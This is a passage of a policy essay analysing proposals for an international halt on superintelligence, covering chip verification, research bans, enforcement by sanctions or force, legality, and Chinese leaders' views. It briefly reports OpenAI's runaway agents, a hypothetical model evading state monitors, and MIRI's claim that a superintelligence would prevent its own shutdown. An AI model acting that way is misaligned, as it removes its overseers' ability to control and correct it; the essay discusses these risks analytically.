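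One advantage, according to Scher, is that governments can monitor AI systems very intensively without violating anyone's rights. This monitoring only works on chips that inspectors know about, and Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. The paper also suggests preventing anyone from building AI that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of a model's training data. Governments could apply that rule to new models, but existing models have already been trained on far more than 5% code.

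In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments should act before such systems exist, and ranks algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. The premise that experts are scarce probably still holds for the most original work, but it is failing for the routine engineering that takes up much of a researcher's time. A research ban that relied mainly on watching people might have been adequate in 2025, but one that began in 2027 would depend far more on finding chips and guarding the weights of existing models.

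### Scientific freedom

Many scientists would object to a research ban even if inspectors could enforce it perfectly. The limits on what they could publish or teach would be vague, and officials could change them. Scher warns that governments could misuse the monitoring for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

The United States has a legally shaky precedent for restricting technical knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates freedom of speech. A ban on AI methods would presumably raise the same question, and it would affect far more people.

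Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions should be as narrow as possible, and that without them governments might eventually have to monitor home computers. They also point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. That precedent is encouraging, but the biologists gave up only a few experiments, while AI researchers would lose the central work of their field. A better model may be the centre that Western governments and Russia set up in 1994 to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for peaceful work. Good salaries for alignment research would make a ban easier to accept and enforce.

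### Leaks

Another objection is that ideas get out. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on nuclear chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. By 1940 physicists in the United States were withholding papers, including a measurement showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists wrongly ruled out graphite and relied on scarce heavy water, which probably slowed them down.

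In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies obtained many of the details, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat, but it worked as well as it did because a bomb also requires huge factories to make the uranium or plutonium.

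For now, chips serve the same role as those factories. If AI did not depend on them, it would be more like cryptography, which is mathematics that anyone can run on an ordinary computer. The United States treated encryption as a military technology until 1996 and put secrecy orders on hundreds of patents, yet strong encryption is now standard on phones.

Scher concedes that algorithmic secrets are often small and hard to protect, and claims only that guarding them would delay a secret project. Some evidence suggests the delay could be useful. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much computing as others to reach the same ability, so the best methods evidently don't reach everyone quickly. But inspections could spread those methods, because auditors from the United States and China would work inside each other's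 laboratories and would remember what they read, whatever a treaty required. This is a strong reason to prefer automatic code review, if it can be made trustworthy.

### A government that cheats

The most worrying precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded its secret work on anthrax, plague and smallpox, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

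Advocates can fairly answer that the convention had no inspectors, while their treaty would have interviews, resident auditors, protected informants and searches. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve the searches. Pasechnik was the kind of informant Scher hopes for. An AI project would also need chips, whereas a biological weapons laboratory can look very much like a vaccine laboratory.

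But Pasechnik defected 17 years after Moscow signed, from a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The AI Futures Project thinks a secret project with the world's missing chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so an informant who took as long as Pasechnik might well come too late. Barnett adds that a government with no secret programme would still have to prove it, which could mean opening classified laboratories to its main rival. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify a research ban. The uncertainty is greatest for a determined government, because it can threaten potential informants and decide which sites inspectors may enter.

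## How would a halt be enforced, and could enforcement start a war?

Inspectors can expose a forbidden project, but governments have to stop it. Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country that suspects another member of a violation first raises a complaint with it. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as their model, allows ten days for the explanation.

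If the explanation isn't good enough, the accuser can ask the Executive Council for a "challenge inspection". The host then has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other members can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

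Members are supposed to try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. Protective Actions may then include "cyber operations to sabotage AI development", the seizure of chips, and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". They must be proportionate, end when the threat does, and not be a pretext for regime change or annexation. The attacker also has to publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop.

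Members could skip most of these steps. The draft waives the milder measures in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any serious attempt to build superintelligence. A member with "credible evidence" may also act alone, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. As with inspections, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

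Countries outside the agreement would face pressure before they did anything wrong. In a post about such countries, MIRI proposes denying them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and banning imports of their AI services so that their companies can't undercut those that follow the rules. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest. Countries that joined would get to use the coalition's computing power for permitted purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones with the costs.

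### Why advocates state the threat openly

Yudkowsky's March 2023 article for TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, made the idea of military enforcement widely known. It argued that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting war less than a violation of the moratorium. Critics recast this as a call to bomb data centres in general, or even to launch nuclear strikes on them. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) answers that the sentence was about states defending a ban already in force, and that conventional missiles would be enough. The correction is fair, although the TIME article did accept some risk of nuclear war to secure a ban.

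Yudkowsky and Soares kept this position when they published their book in 2025. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, in the book's online supplement, they write that military force "may be required" against a state determined to press ahead. They think saving humanity could justify even war if that state chose to escalate.

Advocates of a halt expect force to be used rarely, if ever. Most people pay their taxes without ever meeting a police officer, because they know what would happen if they didn't. Yudkowsky wants the force behind a halt to be similarly "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". If all the major powers say beforehand that they will treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, even a leader who thinks superintelligence is safe has little reason to try building it.

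The greatest danger, on this view, is a misunderstanding. Yudkowsky cites a theory that Hitler took Britain's polite diplomatic warnings over Poland as weakness, and says Saddam Hussein may have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. These examples are a good argument for plain language, but Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence five months before Germany invaded, so Hitler may have understood the threat and doubted that Britain meant it. Clear wording can't remove that kind of doubt, and a threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres would raise a great deal of it.

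### A coalition of rivals

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by David Abecassis, approaches enforcement by comparing the halt to a defensive military coalition, in which rivals set aside their quarrels to defeat a common enemy. Athens and Sparta, for example, fought Persia together. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union on the day Germany invaded it, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Abecassis also cites the Holy League against the Ottomans and the campaign against ISIS, in which the United States and Iran fought on the same side.

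The comparison is meant to explain why countries would accept large costs and work with governments they distrust. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP. The comparison also explains why the halt would apply to countries that never signed, since a coalition doesn't need its enemy's consent. Abecassis argues that the promise of superintelligence attracts some powerful people so strongly that nobody can deter them. The coalition therefore has to make building it impossible.

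This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's hope that the coalition will rarely have to carry out a clear threat. If some leaders can't be deterred, the coalition will sometimes have to use force, unless it controls chips well enough to keep those leaders from getting them. Export controls may therefore matter more than the threat of airstrikes.

Abecassis acknowledges the possible objection that the threat from superintelligence isn't clear, external or defeatable. The first two points are serious. The Soviet Union had a pact with Germany until the day German troops crossed its border, and only then joined Britain. If governments need an equally obvious attack by AI to unite them, they may unite too late. The historical coalitions also faced an outside enemy, whereas the two countries most capable of building superintelligence would lead this one. They would have to spend much of their effort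 watching each other.

Such alliances have also been short-lived. The longest on Abecassis' list, the Chinese one, lasted about ten years, and then the two sides went back to their civil war. MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades. Abecassis notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat. The threat from superintelligence would remain, but a successful halt might make it look less urgent every year.

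### Three kinds of offender

Enforcement looks most workable against a small country outside the agreement. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, such a country couldn't make advanced chips or legally buy them, and the ones it already had would gradually wear out. Even with 16,000 smuggled H100s running in the faster 8-bit format, it would need about a year to do a training run the size of Grok 4's. That would give the coalition time to try diplomacy and sanctions, and a cyberattack if those failed.

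Enforcement is harder against a small country that has nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky says that if North Korea, which may have around 50, ran an unmonitored data centre, the great powers should threaten to destroy it with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear strike, since that would end badly for it. He is probably right, but in 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, the United States considered attacking its reactor and held back, largely for fear of a war that would devastate South Korea. To carry out such a strike, a government would need to fear superintelligence much more than the Clinton administration feared a North Korean bomb.

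Stopping a private group wouldn't require a war. The police could arrest its members and seize its chips, as they would for any other dangerous crime, and the main difficulty would be finding the group. If a government refuses to act against a group on its territory, the dispute is then between states. Yudkowsky insists that only states should use force, and condemns attacks such as the firebombing of Sam Altman's house, partly because they wouldn't work. If one company were ruined, its rivals could buy the chips it no longer wanted, so even someone with no moral objection to violence couldn't stop AI that way.

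Enforcement would be hardest against China or the United States. Even if one of them blocked the council, the draft would let the other attack, and members promise not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action. It is very hard to believe that Beijing would launch missiles at a data centre in Virginia, or that Washington would keep its promise not to retaliate if Beijing did.

Covert sabotage is more believable. Oscar Delaney, who examines the case for deterrence without a treaty in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is among those who doubt that great powers would have the foresight to act against a rival in time. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that security agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them. But a cyberattack may only delay a project, and a government that expects an attack can prepare for it.

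The most credible threat either country can make is to resume the race. MIRI warns that this could happen if one country rushed to build superintelligence and the others weren't sure they could stop it. In the two-country example, a country caught cheating ended up with 40, as if it had lost the race. If the race resumes instead, and the cheat's head start gives it a 60% chance of winning, getting caught leaves it with 76(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk of catastrophe. To deter cheating, the chance of catching a cheat must then be above 46% at *p* = 10%, up from 20%, and above 83% at *p* = 0, up from 33%. Resuming the race is a much weaker deterrent than stopping the project, and weaker still for whichever country started out behind.

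### How much time breakout would leave

Which of these measures governments could use depends on the breakout time, which is how long a country would need to build superintelligence after breaking the agreement. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, and Iran agreed to serious limits in 2015. Pressure of that kind might work if breakout took ten years. If it took six months, sanctions would hardly have begun to hurt, and the other members would have to choose quickly between attacking, racing to build superintelligence themselves, and doing nothing. A short breakout time can therefore make war more likely as well as making the halt easier to break.

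MIRI's draft lets countries keep their existing chips, which shortens breakout time considerably. A million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six days, roughly as long as the draft gives an accused country to explain itself and give access to its sites. Building superintelligence would take longer, but perhaps only months if the government resumed development with thousands of copies of an AI that was good at AI research.

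Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They left this out of their treaty to make it easier to accept and to let people keep using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and political will would be enough. That optimism is reasonable for small countries, but the extra years would matter far more between the United States and China, where the threat of force is least believable. A compromise would be to disable the chips that aren't needed to run approved models.

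### Iraq, Iran and North Korea

MIRI cites several cases of enforcement against nuclear programmes as precedents. These cases show that governments will sometimes use force to stop a dangerous technology, but with mixed results.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. This set back Iraq's plutonium route to a bomb, but Saddam Hussein responded with a secret programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors failed to notice before the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, UN inspectors oversaw the destruction of Iraq's weapons. When Iraq stopped cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed it in 1998, and inspectors didn't return for four years. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction, and found no stockpiles. Inspections and sanctions had worked better than the governments enforcing them realised. But they had worked on a country that had just lost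 a war, and China and the United States are unlikely to be in that position.

The Stuxnet computer virus, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2010. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from most sanctions, but the United States left it in 2018. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Yudkowsky and Soares present the American strike as evidence that this kind of enforcement has worked before.

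A year and a half later, the bombing had worked only in part. It had destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In October 2026, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) saw no evidence that Iran had repaired the sites struck in 2025 and 2026, according to PTI's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Force had therefore delayed the programme substantially.

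But the bombing also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Iran has not let them back into the bombed sites, and in June the IAEA had no information on the country's stockpile of enriched uranium (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). The uranium of concern is about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is fairly close to weapons grade. The remaining enrichment plant is underground at Isfahan, and The National reported that the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it holds nuclear material (*IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). In November the United States and three European powers were still asking Iran to admit inspectors and accusing it of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

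An attack on an AI project could drive the work into hiding. Missiles can destroy chips, and a country under export controls would struggle to replace them, which makes force more useful against AI than against a nuclear programme with its own uranium. But the model's weights are much harder to destroy because they could fit on a portable drive, and the researchers would still know what they had learned. After an attack, the government would have a strong reason to hide its remaining chips in smaller sites and expel the inspectors.

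North Korea is the clearest failure of nuclear non-proliferation. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, despite heavy pressure and, later, crippling sanctions. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) argues that the treaty still worked, because inspectors exposed the cheating and gave other governments grounds to act. That led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, a deal to freeze the programme. The treaty may also look better because the first test came 21 years after North Korea joined, which is a long delay. But MIRI thinks a single superintelligence might end the world, which one more nuclear power did not do, so a halt would need better enforcement than the nuclear treaty has had.

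### Would it be legal?

MIRI's draft treats an attack on a superintelligence project as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The usual reading of international law is much narrower. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* lists two exceptions to the ban on force: Security Council authorisation, and self-defence in response to an armed attack. It finds that neither applied to the American attack on Iran. Training an AI model, however dangerous, is even harder to describe as an armed attack.

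Stating the threat in advance may also be unlawful, because the UN Charter generally prohibits threatening force as well as using it, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes in a paper on nuclear-armed states. This is a problem for advocates, whose case that enforcement would be safe depends on making the threat explicit. Members could agree to some enforcement against themselves, but they can't sign away the rights of a country that never joined. A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's TIME article knew of no treaty that authorised force against a non-member that hadn't attacked anyone, and pointed out that Israel's strike on Osirak was illegal.

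The Security Council could legally authorize enforcement against a project in a small country. If the United States and China both wanted to stop the project, only Russia, Britain or France could veto the resolution. The Council could not authorize enforcement against the United States or China, because each could veto it.

Attacking a data centre to enforce a halt might also break the laws of war, which make it a legitimate target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre where a company trains AI might not meet that test, and it may also serve hospitals and banks. On 1 March 2026, drones hit three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, this was the first documented case of a military deliberately attacking commercial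 data centres.

Governments have ignored such rules before, and would probably do so again if they believed their survival was at stake. The legal doubts would still matter, because countries that considered an attack illegal would be less likely to support it and more likely to help the victim.

### Could enforcement cause the catastrophe?

One objection to a halt is that enforcing it could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky answers that fear of a nuclear attack shouldn't let one country "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth". Whether he is right depends on how large the risk of nuclear war is compared with the risk from superintelligence.

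Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's project has a 20% chance of producing superintelligence, which would have a 10% chance of killing everyone. An attack certain to end the project would remove a 2% chance of extinction. A government that considered extinction ten times as bad as a nuclear war should accept up to a 20% chance of starting one. If it thought superintelligence had only a 1% chance of killing everyone, the limit would fall to 2%. Both limits would halve if the attack had only a 50% chance of ending the project. Iran's experience suggests that governments shouldn't count on better odds.

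They would halve again if half of all alarms were false. An attack prompted by a false alarm would carry the full risk of war without preventing anything. False alarms may be the most worrying part, because the draft lets each government judge for itself whether its evidence is credible, possibly within days. The United States had more than a year to examine its evidence against Iraq and still got it wrong.

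Scher and colleagues point out that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks necessary for its security. A treaty with inspectors might still make war less likely, provided governments had to ask for an inspection before they used force. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside Yudkowsky and Soares's book, let a simple majority of a 15-member council approve an inspection, so neither the United States nor China could have blocked one alone. MIRI's later version gave both countries a veto, which may make them more willing to sign but could leave a frightened government with no lawful way to check its suspicions before acting on them.

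## What do advocates assume about China's leaders, and does the evidence bear it out?

A halt needs Beijing's signature, and its advocates think they could eventually get it. That hope combines four assumptions that people often run together:

1. China's leaders already take seriously the risk of losing control of AI.
2. They would take it seriously if they saw the evidence.
3. If they took it seriously, they would accept a halt.
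4. If they accepted a halt, they would keep to it.

Scher and colleagues don't claim the first assumption holds, at least as of mid-2025, and base their case on the second. They say less in defence of the third. Abecassis assumes, in the comparison with wartime coalitions, that governments facing a common threat will join forces, and Miotti's claim that no country has an interest in an uncontrollable superintelligence leads to much the same conclusion. None of them simply assumes the fourth, which is why the draft treaty provides for inspectors. But the draft would also let China block inspections on its own territory, so it relies on Chinese good faith, perhaps more than its drafters would like.

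Opponents often deny the third assumption without examining the first two. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common argument in AI safety discussions that America can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Thompson adds that many people in the industry who defend American strategy this way begin by admitting they aren't China experts.

### What Xi and his government have said

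Chinese officials build policy around Xi Jinping's words, so those words are the best evidence on whether the leadership is worried now. Xi has chaired two Politburo study sessions on AI, as Yu Xiaohui (2026) notes in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, an article on the AI frontier and international competition published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Yu, who heads a government research academy, presents faster AI development as a strategic question for the country. At the second session, in April 2025, Xi also spoke of unprecedented risks and called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies.

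In July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the translation given in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, he called for attention to AI's "endogenous and derivative risks", which roughly means dangers in the technology itself and dangers that follow from its use. He also wanted to "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control". ChinaTalk concludes that Xi has put technical AI safety on the highest policy agenda. He repeated the point about human control in Washington in September, according to Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

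A leader who says this has evidently heard of the problem. But these statements don't explain how AI might escape human control or how likely that is, or offer to give anything up to prevent it. The Shanghai speech also put development first. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), the state news agency's commentary on the speech, lists openness and innovation as the first of Xi's four proposals and risk as the second.

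Xi also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on the website of the journal Qiushi, explains what "steadily" means. It mentions biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data, but not AI that resists its operators. It also warns that stability without speed is stagnation, which anyone in Beijing who wanted to reject a halt could cite.

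China's main new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, has a similar emphasis. China launched it in Shanghai in July to help developing countries speed up their use of AI, and Xinhua describes it as the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to the technology. Beijing could presumably widen that mandate, but for now the organisation would be an odd body to oversee a treaty to stop AI development.

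Official plans are more binding than speeches, and they mostly promote AI. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 calls for expanding "AI plus", the policy of putting AI into factories, services and government. China also has enforceable rules on AI. Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, describes a system of filing, assessment, technical standards and government oversight that has grown in stages since 2022. Most of the rules cover what AI services show the public, and companies can comply with all of them while training more capable models.

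A safety framework that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2025 addresses loss of control more clearly. Preventing it is a guiding principle of the framework, but the framework is not legally binding and sets no limit on capabilities. Beijing released an updated version in September 2026, around the time it rejected Amodei's proposal to pace AI development, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). So the Chinese government can worry about losing control of AI and still see no reason to slow down.

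Xi's agreements with American presidents have been either narrow or vague. In 2024 he and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little more had followed by May 2026, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. In September he and Trump added a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Channing Lee. In November Trump said they had also agreed on "joint guardrails", and his Treasury secretary said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. But jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, found little more detail in China's own record of the meeting. Nothing the two governments have announced requires either to slow down, so these agreements are almost no evidence of whether Beijing would accept one that did.

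### The Party journal and human survival

The most alarming text with official backing appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. According to a summary by jacquesthibs, the article warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. MIRI gives a very similar warning. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

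The article has limits as evidence for the advocates. It doesn't call for slowing down. The Chinese term it uses, 智能爆发, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and some Chinese readers take it that way. That reading would weaken the link to recursive self-improvement. Some may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy.

The texts in *Qiushi* that bind officials are usually by Xi. Manoj's *deep dive into qiushis latest edition* describes a 2026 issue that led with an extract from Xi's speech at a January Politburo session on cultivating future industries. An article in the journal by someone else is probably a sign that officials may discuss an idea, not an instruction to act on it. That still helps advocates, because nobody can now say that only Westerners are allowed to express a fear of extinction.

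A quite different view had appeared in June in Hongqi Wengao, *Qiushi*'s sister publication. Its set of essays *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) includes one by Yang Jianlei, who argues that panic about machines replacing people could cloud thinking and lead to strategic misjudgement. In Yang's Marxist account, AI is a tool of production with no will or moral responsibility of its own. In July a writer on *Qiushi*'s website called loss of control a risk that more and more people consider real, and the warning about human survival followed in November. This may be a trend, which would considerably strengthen MIRI's second assumption, but the three authors may just disagree, and three texts are too few to tell.

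### Scientists, scholars and the press

Some Chinese scientists go further than the officials. The best known is Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who also runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Zeng signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which MIRI cites in support of its position. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng about superintelligence and the call to prohibit it (*为何全球关注超级人工智能*, Peng and Zeng 2026). The English version appeared in February as *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry* (Zeng and Peng 2026).

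At a forum in Beijing in July, Zeng said that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, and that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI (Guancha, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*, 2026). Other senior figures have taken similar positions. In 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, joined Western colleagues in a statement from Beijing saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This demand is narrower than a halt but addresses the same danger.

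Scientists can't commit the government to anything, but they influence it. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a blog post on three leading researchers, borrows Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the experts who inspire and frame Chinese policy before officials write it. If Beijing ever came to support a halt, the argument would probably reach it through people like Zeng and Yao rather than through MIRI.

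Not every Chinese scholar who takes AI seriously wants limits on it. In *作答人工智能发展的时代之问*, an essay for a Party magazine in Jiangsu, Tang Shiqi (2026), who heads Peking University's school of international studies, says he thinks AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human minds. He leaves open whether it will also overtake people in intuition and feeling. He expects human relations with AI to be complicated and dangerous as long as humans deceive, plunder and fight each other. But he concludes that people shouldn't simply lay down AI's future path and should first learn to live decently with one another, which is a rather different answer from a treaty capping training at 10^24 FLOP.

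The state-controlled press is harder to summarise because the same newspaper may report warnings about AI and attack proposals to slow it down. On 10 September 2026 a Chinese news site carried a *Global Times* report on Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, which Cowhig translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Eight days later the newspaper investigated the slowdown proposals from Amodei, Altman and Musk. Its article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), found "an ulterior motive", which was to maintain market dominance.

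Much of its case is about hypocrisy. Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans for a share sale that could raise $100 billion, and OpenAI had released a new model earlier that month. One analyst, Zhang Xiaorong, said the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Another, Liu Dian, argued that expensive tests and audits would slow competitors more than the leaders. Similar complaints are common in the United States, and the newspaper quoted one from David Sacks, a former White House official. These objections are fair against rules that companies write for themselves, but much weaker against a treaty that would stop Anthropic and OpenAI from training anything new.

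Americans are also suspicious of China's motives. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Beijing's diplomacy on AI rules as a threat to American leadership. If each government sees the other's safety proposals as a bid for advantage, it will respond to a sincere proposal in about the same way as to a cynical one.

### Would more evidence persuade them?

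OpenAI's runaway agents provided something close to a test of MIRI's second assumption. Zhong (2026) wrote about them on *Qiushi*'s website in July, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?").

Zhong understood the problem well. The essay explains Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the whole planet into paper clips because nobody gave it any other goal. It points out that even if each thing an AI says is safe, hundreds or thousands of small steps may add up to something that isn't. Western advocates could have written most of this. But Zhong said that refusing to develop or use AI was definitely not the answer. Zhong blamed the accident on America's market-led approach, saying it paid too little attention to safety, and recommended governing AI better while continuing to develop it.

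Other commentators have drawn the same lesson more bluntly. Yu Yongjie's *Beijing Youth Daily* column *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (2026, "The people to fear most are those holding the 'deadly weapon'") asks why people in the West are so much more anxious about AI than people in the East. Yu argues that Western companies can buy political influence and nobody can really restrain them, whereas a strong Chinese state will correct any force that harms society. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), which The Straits Times reprinted from *The New York Times*, suggests that Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and rounding up the people responsible.

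The main disagreement is over whether a state could regain control of an AI that misbehaves. Zhong and Yu accept that AI can misbehave but expect a capable state to bring it back under control, and to them an accident at an American company only confirms this. MIRI claims that no state could shut down a superintelligence, because it would foresee the attempt and prevent it. Another American accident is unlikely to resolve this disagreement. An accident in a Chinese laboratory under close official supervision, or an experiment by Chinese scientists in which a Chinese model evaded state monitors, would be much harder to dismiss.

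Evidence has already changed some minds in Beijing, though not in the way MIRI hopes. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials first reacted to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview by suspecting American hype, or a pretext for denying China access. They later began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained exposed.

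This gave Beijing a reason to discuss misuse, escalation and crisis communication, but also a reason to want a Mythos of its own. Lee adds that the leadership sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog the United States, so it will probably tighten the rules and speed up development at the same time. Situational Awareness predicts, more bleakly, that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" it will have a clear path to being competitive. Some of the evidence that MIRI wants to show Chinese leaders is about how powerful AI is becoming, and they may find that part more persuasive than the rest.

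In *How China became climate-pilled*, Kyle Chan (2026) offers a more hopeful comparison. He argues that Chinese policymakers now sincerely believe in the dangers of climate change, a change he dates to the late 2000s. If they cared only about energy security, they wouldn't be working so hard to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. Chan thinks AI safety has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

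The comparison supports the second assumption better than the third. At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, after the turning point Chan describes, China still resisted binding international limits on its emissions. It later set its own targets under the Paris Agreement and kept building coal plants. China also had much to gain from climate policy, and it now makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries. A halt on superintelligence would offer Chinese industry no comparable gain. If AI policy followed the same course, China's leaders might become sincerely worried over ten years and then prefer voluntary national measures, which would not be a halt.

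### Is China racing at all?

People who know China well disagree about whether it is trying to build superintelligence, and many have long thought that it isn't. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, a *New York Times* podcast interview, Chan says China's approach is quite different from the American focus on AGI and on something approaching a "machine god". In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), Di Dongsheng of Renmin University in Beijing similarly thinks China is pursuing practical uses across the economy rather than speculative breakthroughs. In *Chinese AI*, on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Brian Tse of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI said that Chinese developers think less than American ones about timelines and self-improvement, and more about useful products.

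Their behaviour used to fit this description fairly well. Chinese companies gave away their models' weights and published their methods, which would be strange if they were racing to build a decisive weapon. Beijing also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chips after Washington allowed their sale.

The companies have become harder to describe this way. In January 2026, leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke at a Beijing summit called AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). By November, jacquesthibs reports, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. It seems to jacquesthibs that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If that's right, they may start recursive self-improvement, the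 process MIRI fears most, without expecting it to go very far.

The government's position is somewhere between these descriptions. Its plans focus mainly on spreading AI through the economy, but Yang also complains in the essay that China has followed others' breakthroughs for too long and should learn to lead. It's possible that Beijing isn't racing for superintelligence but some Chinese companies are, with the government's encouragement and without its full attention.

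If China is racing to build superintelligence, its leaders believe that it is possible, which is half of what MIRI needs them to believe. They would also have good reason to fear an American victory, so they would greatly value an agreement that stopped America. But they would also see an enormous gain from cheating, and a country that has already organised a national effort would have more people, chips and secret sites to cheat with.

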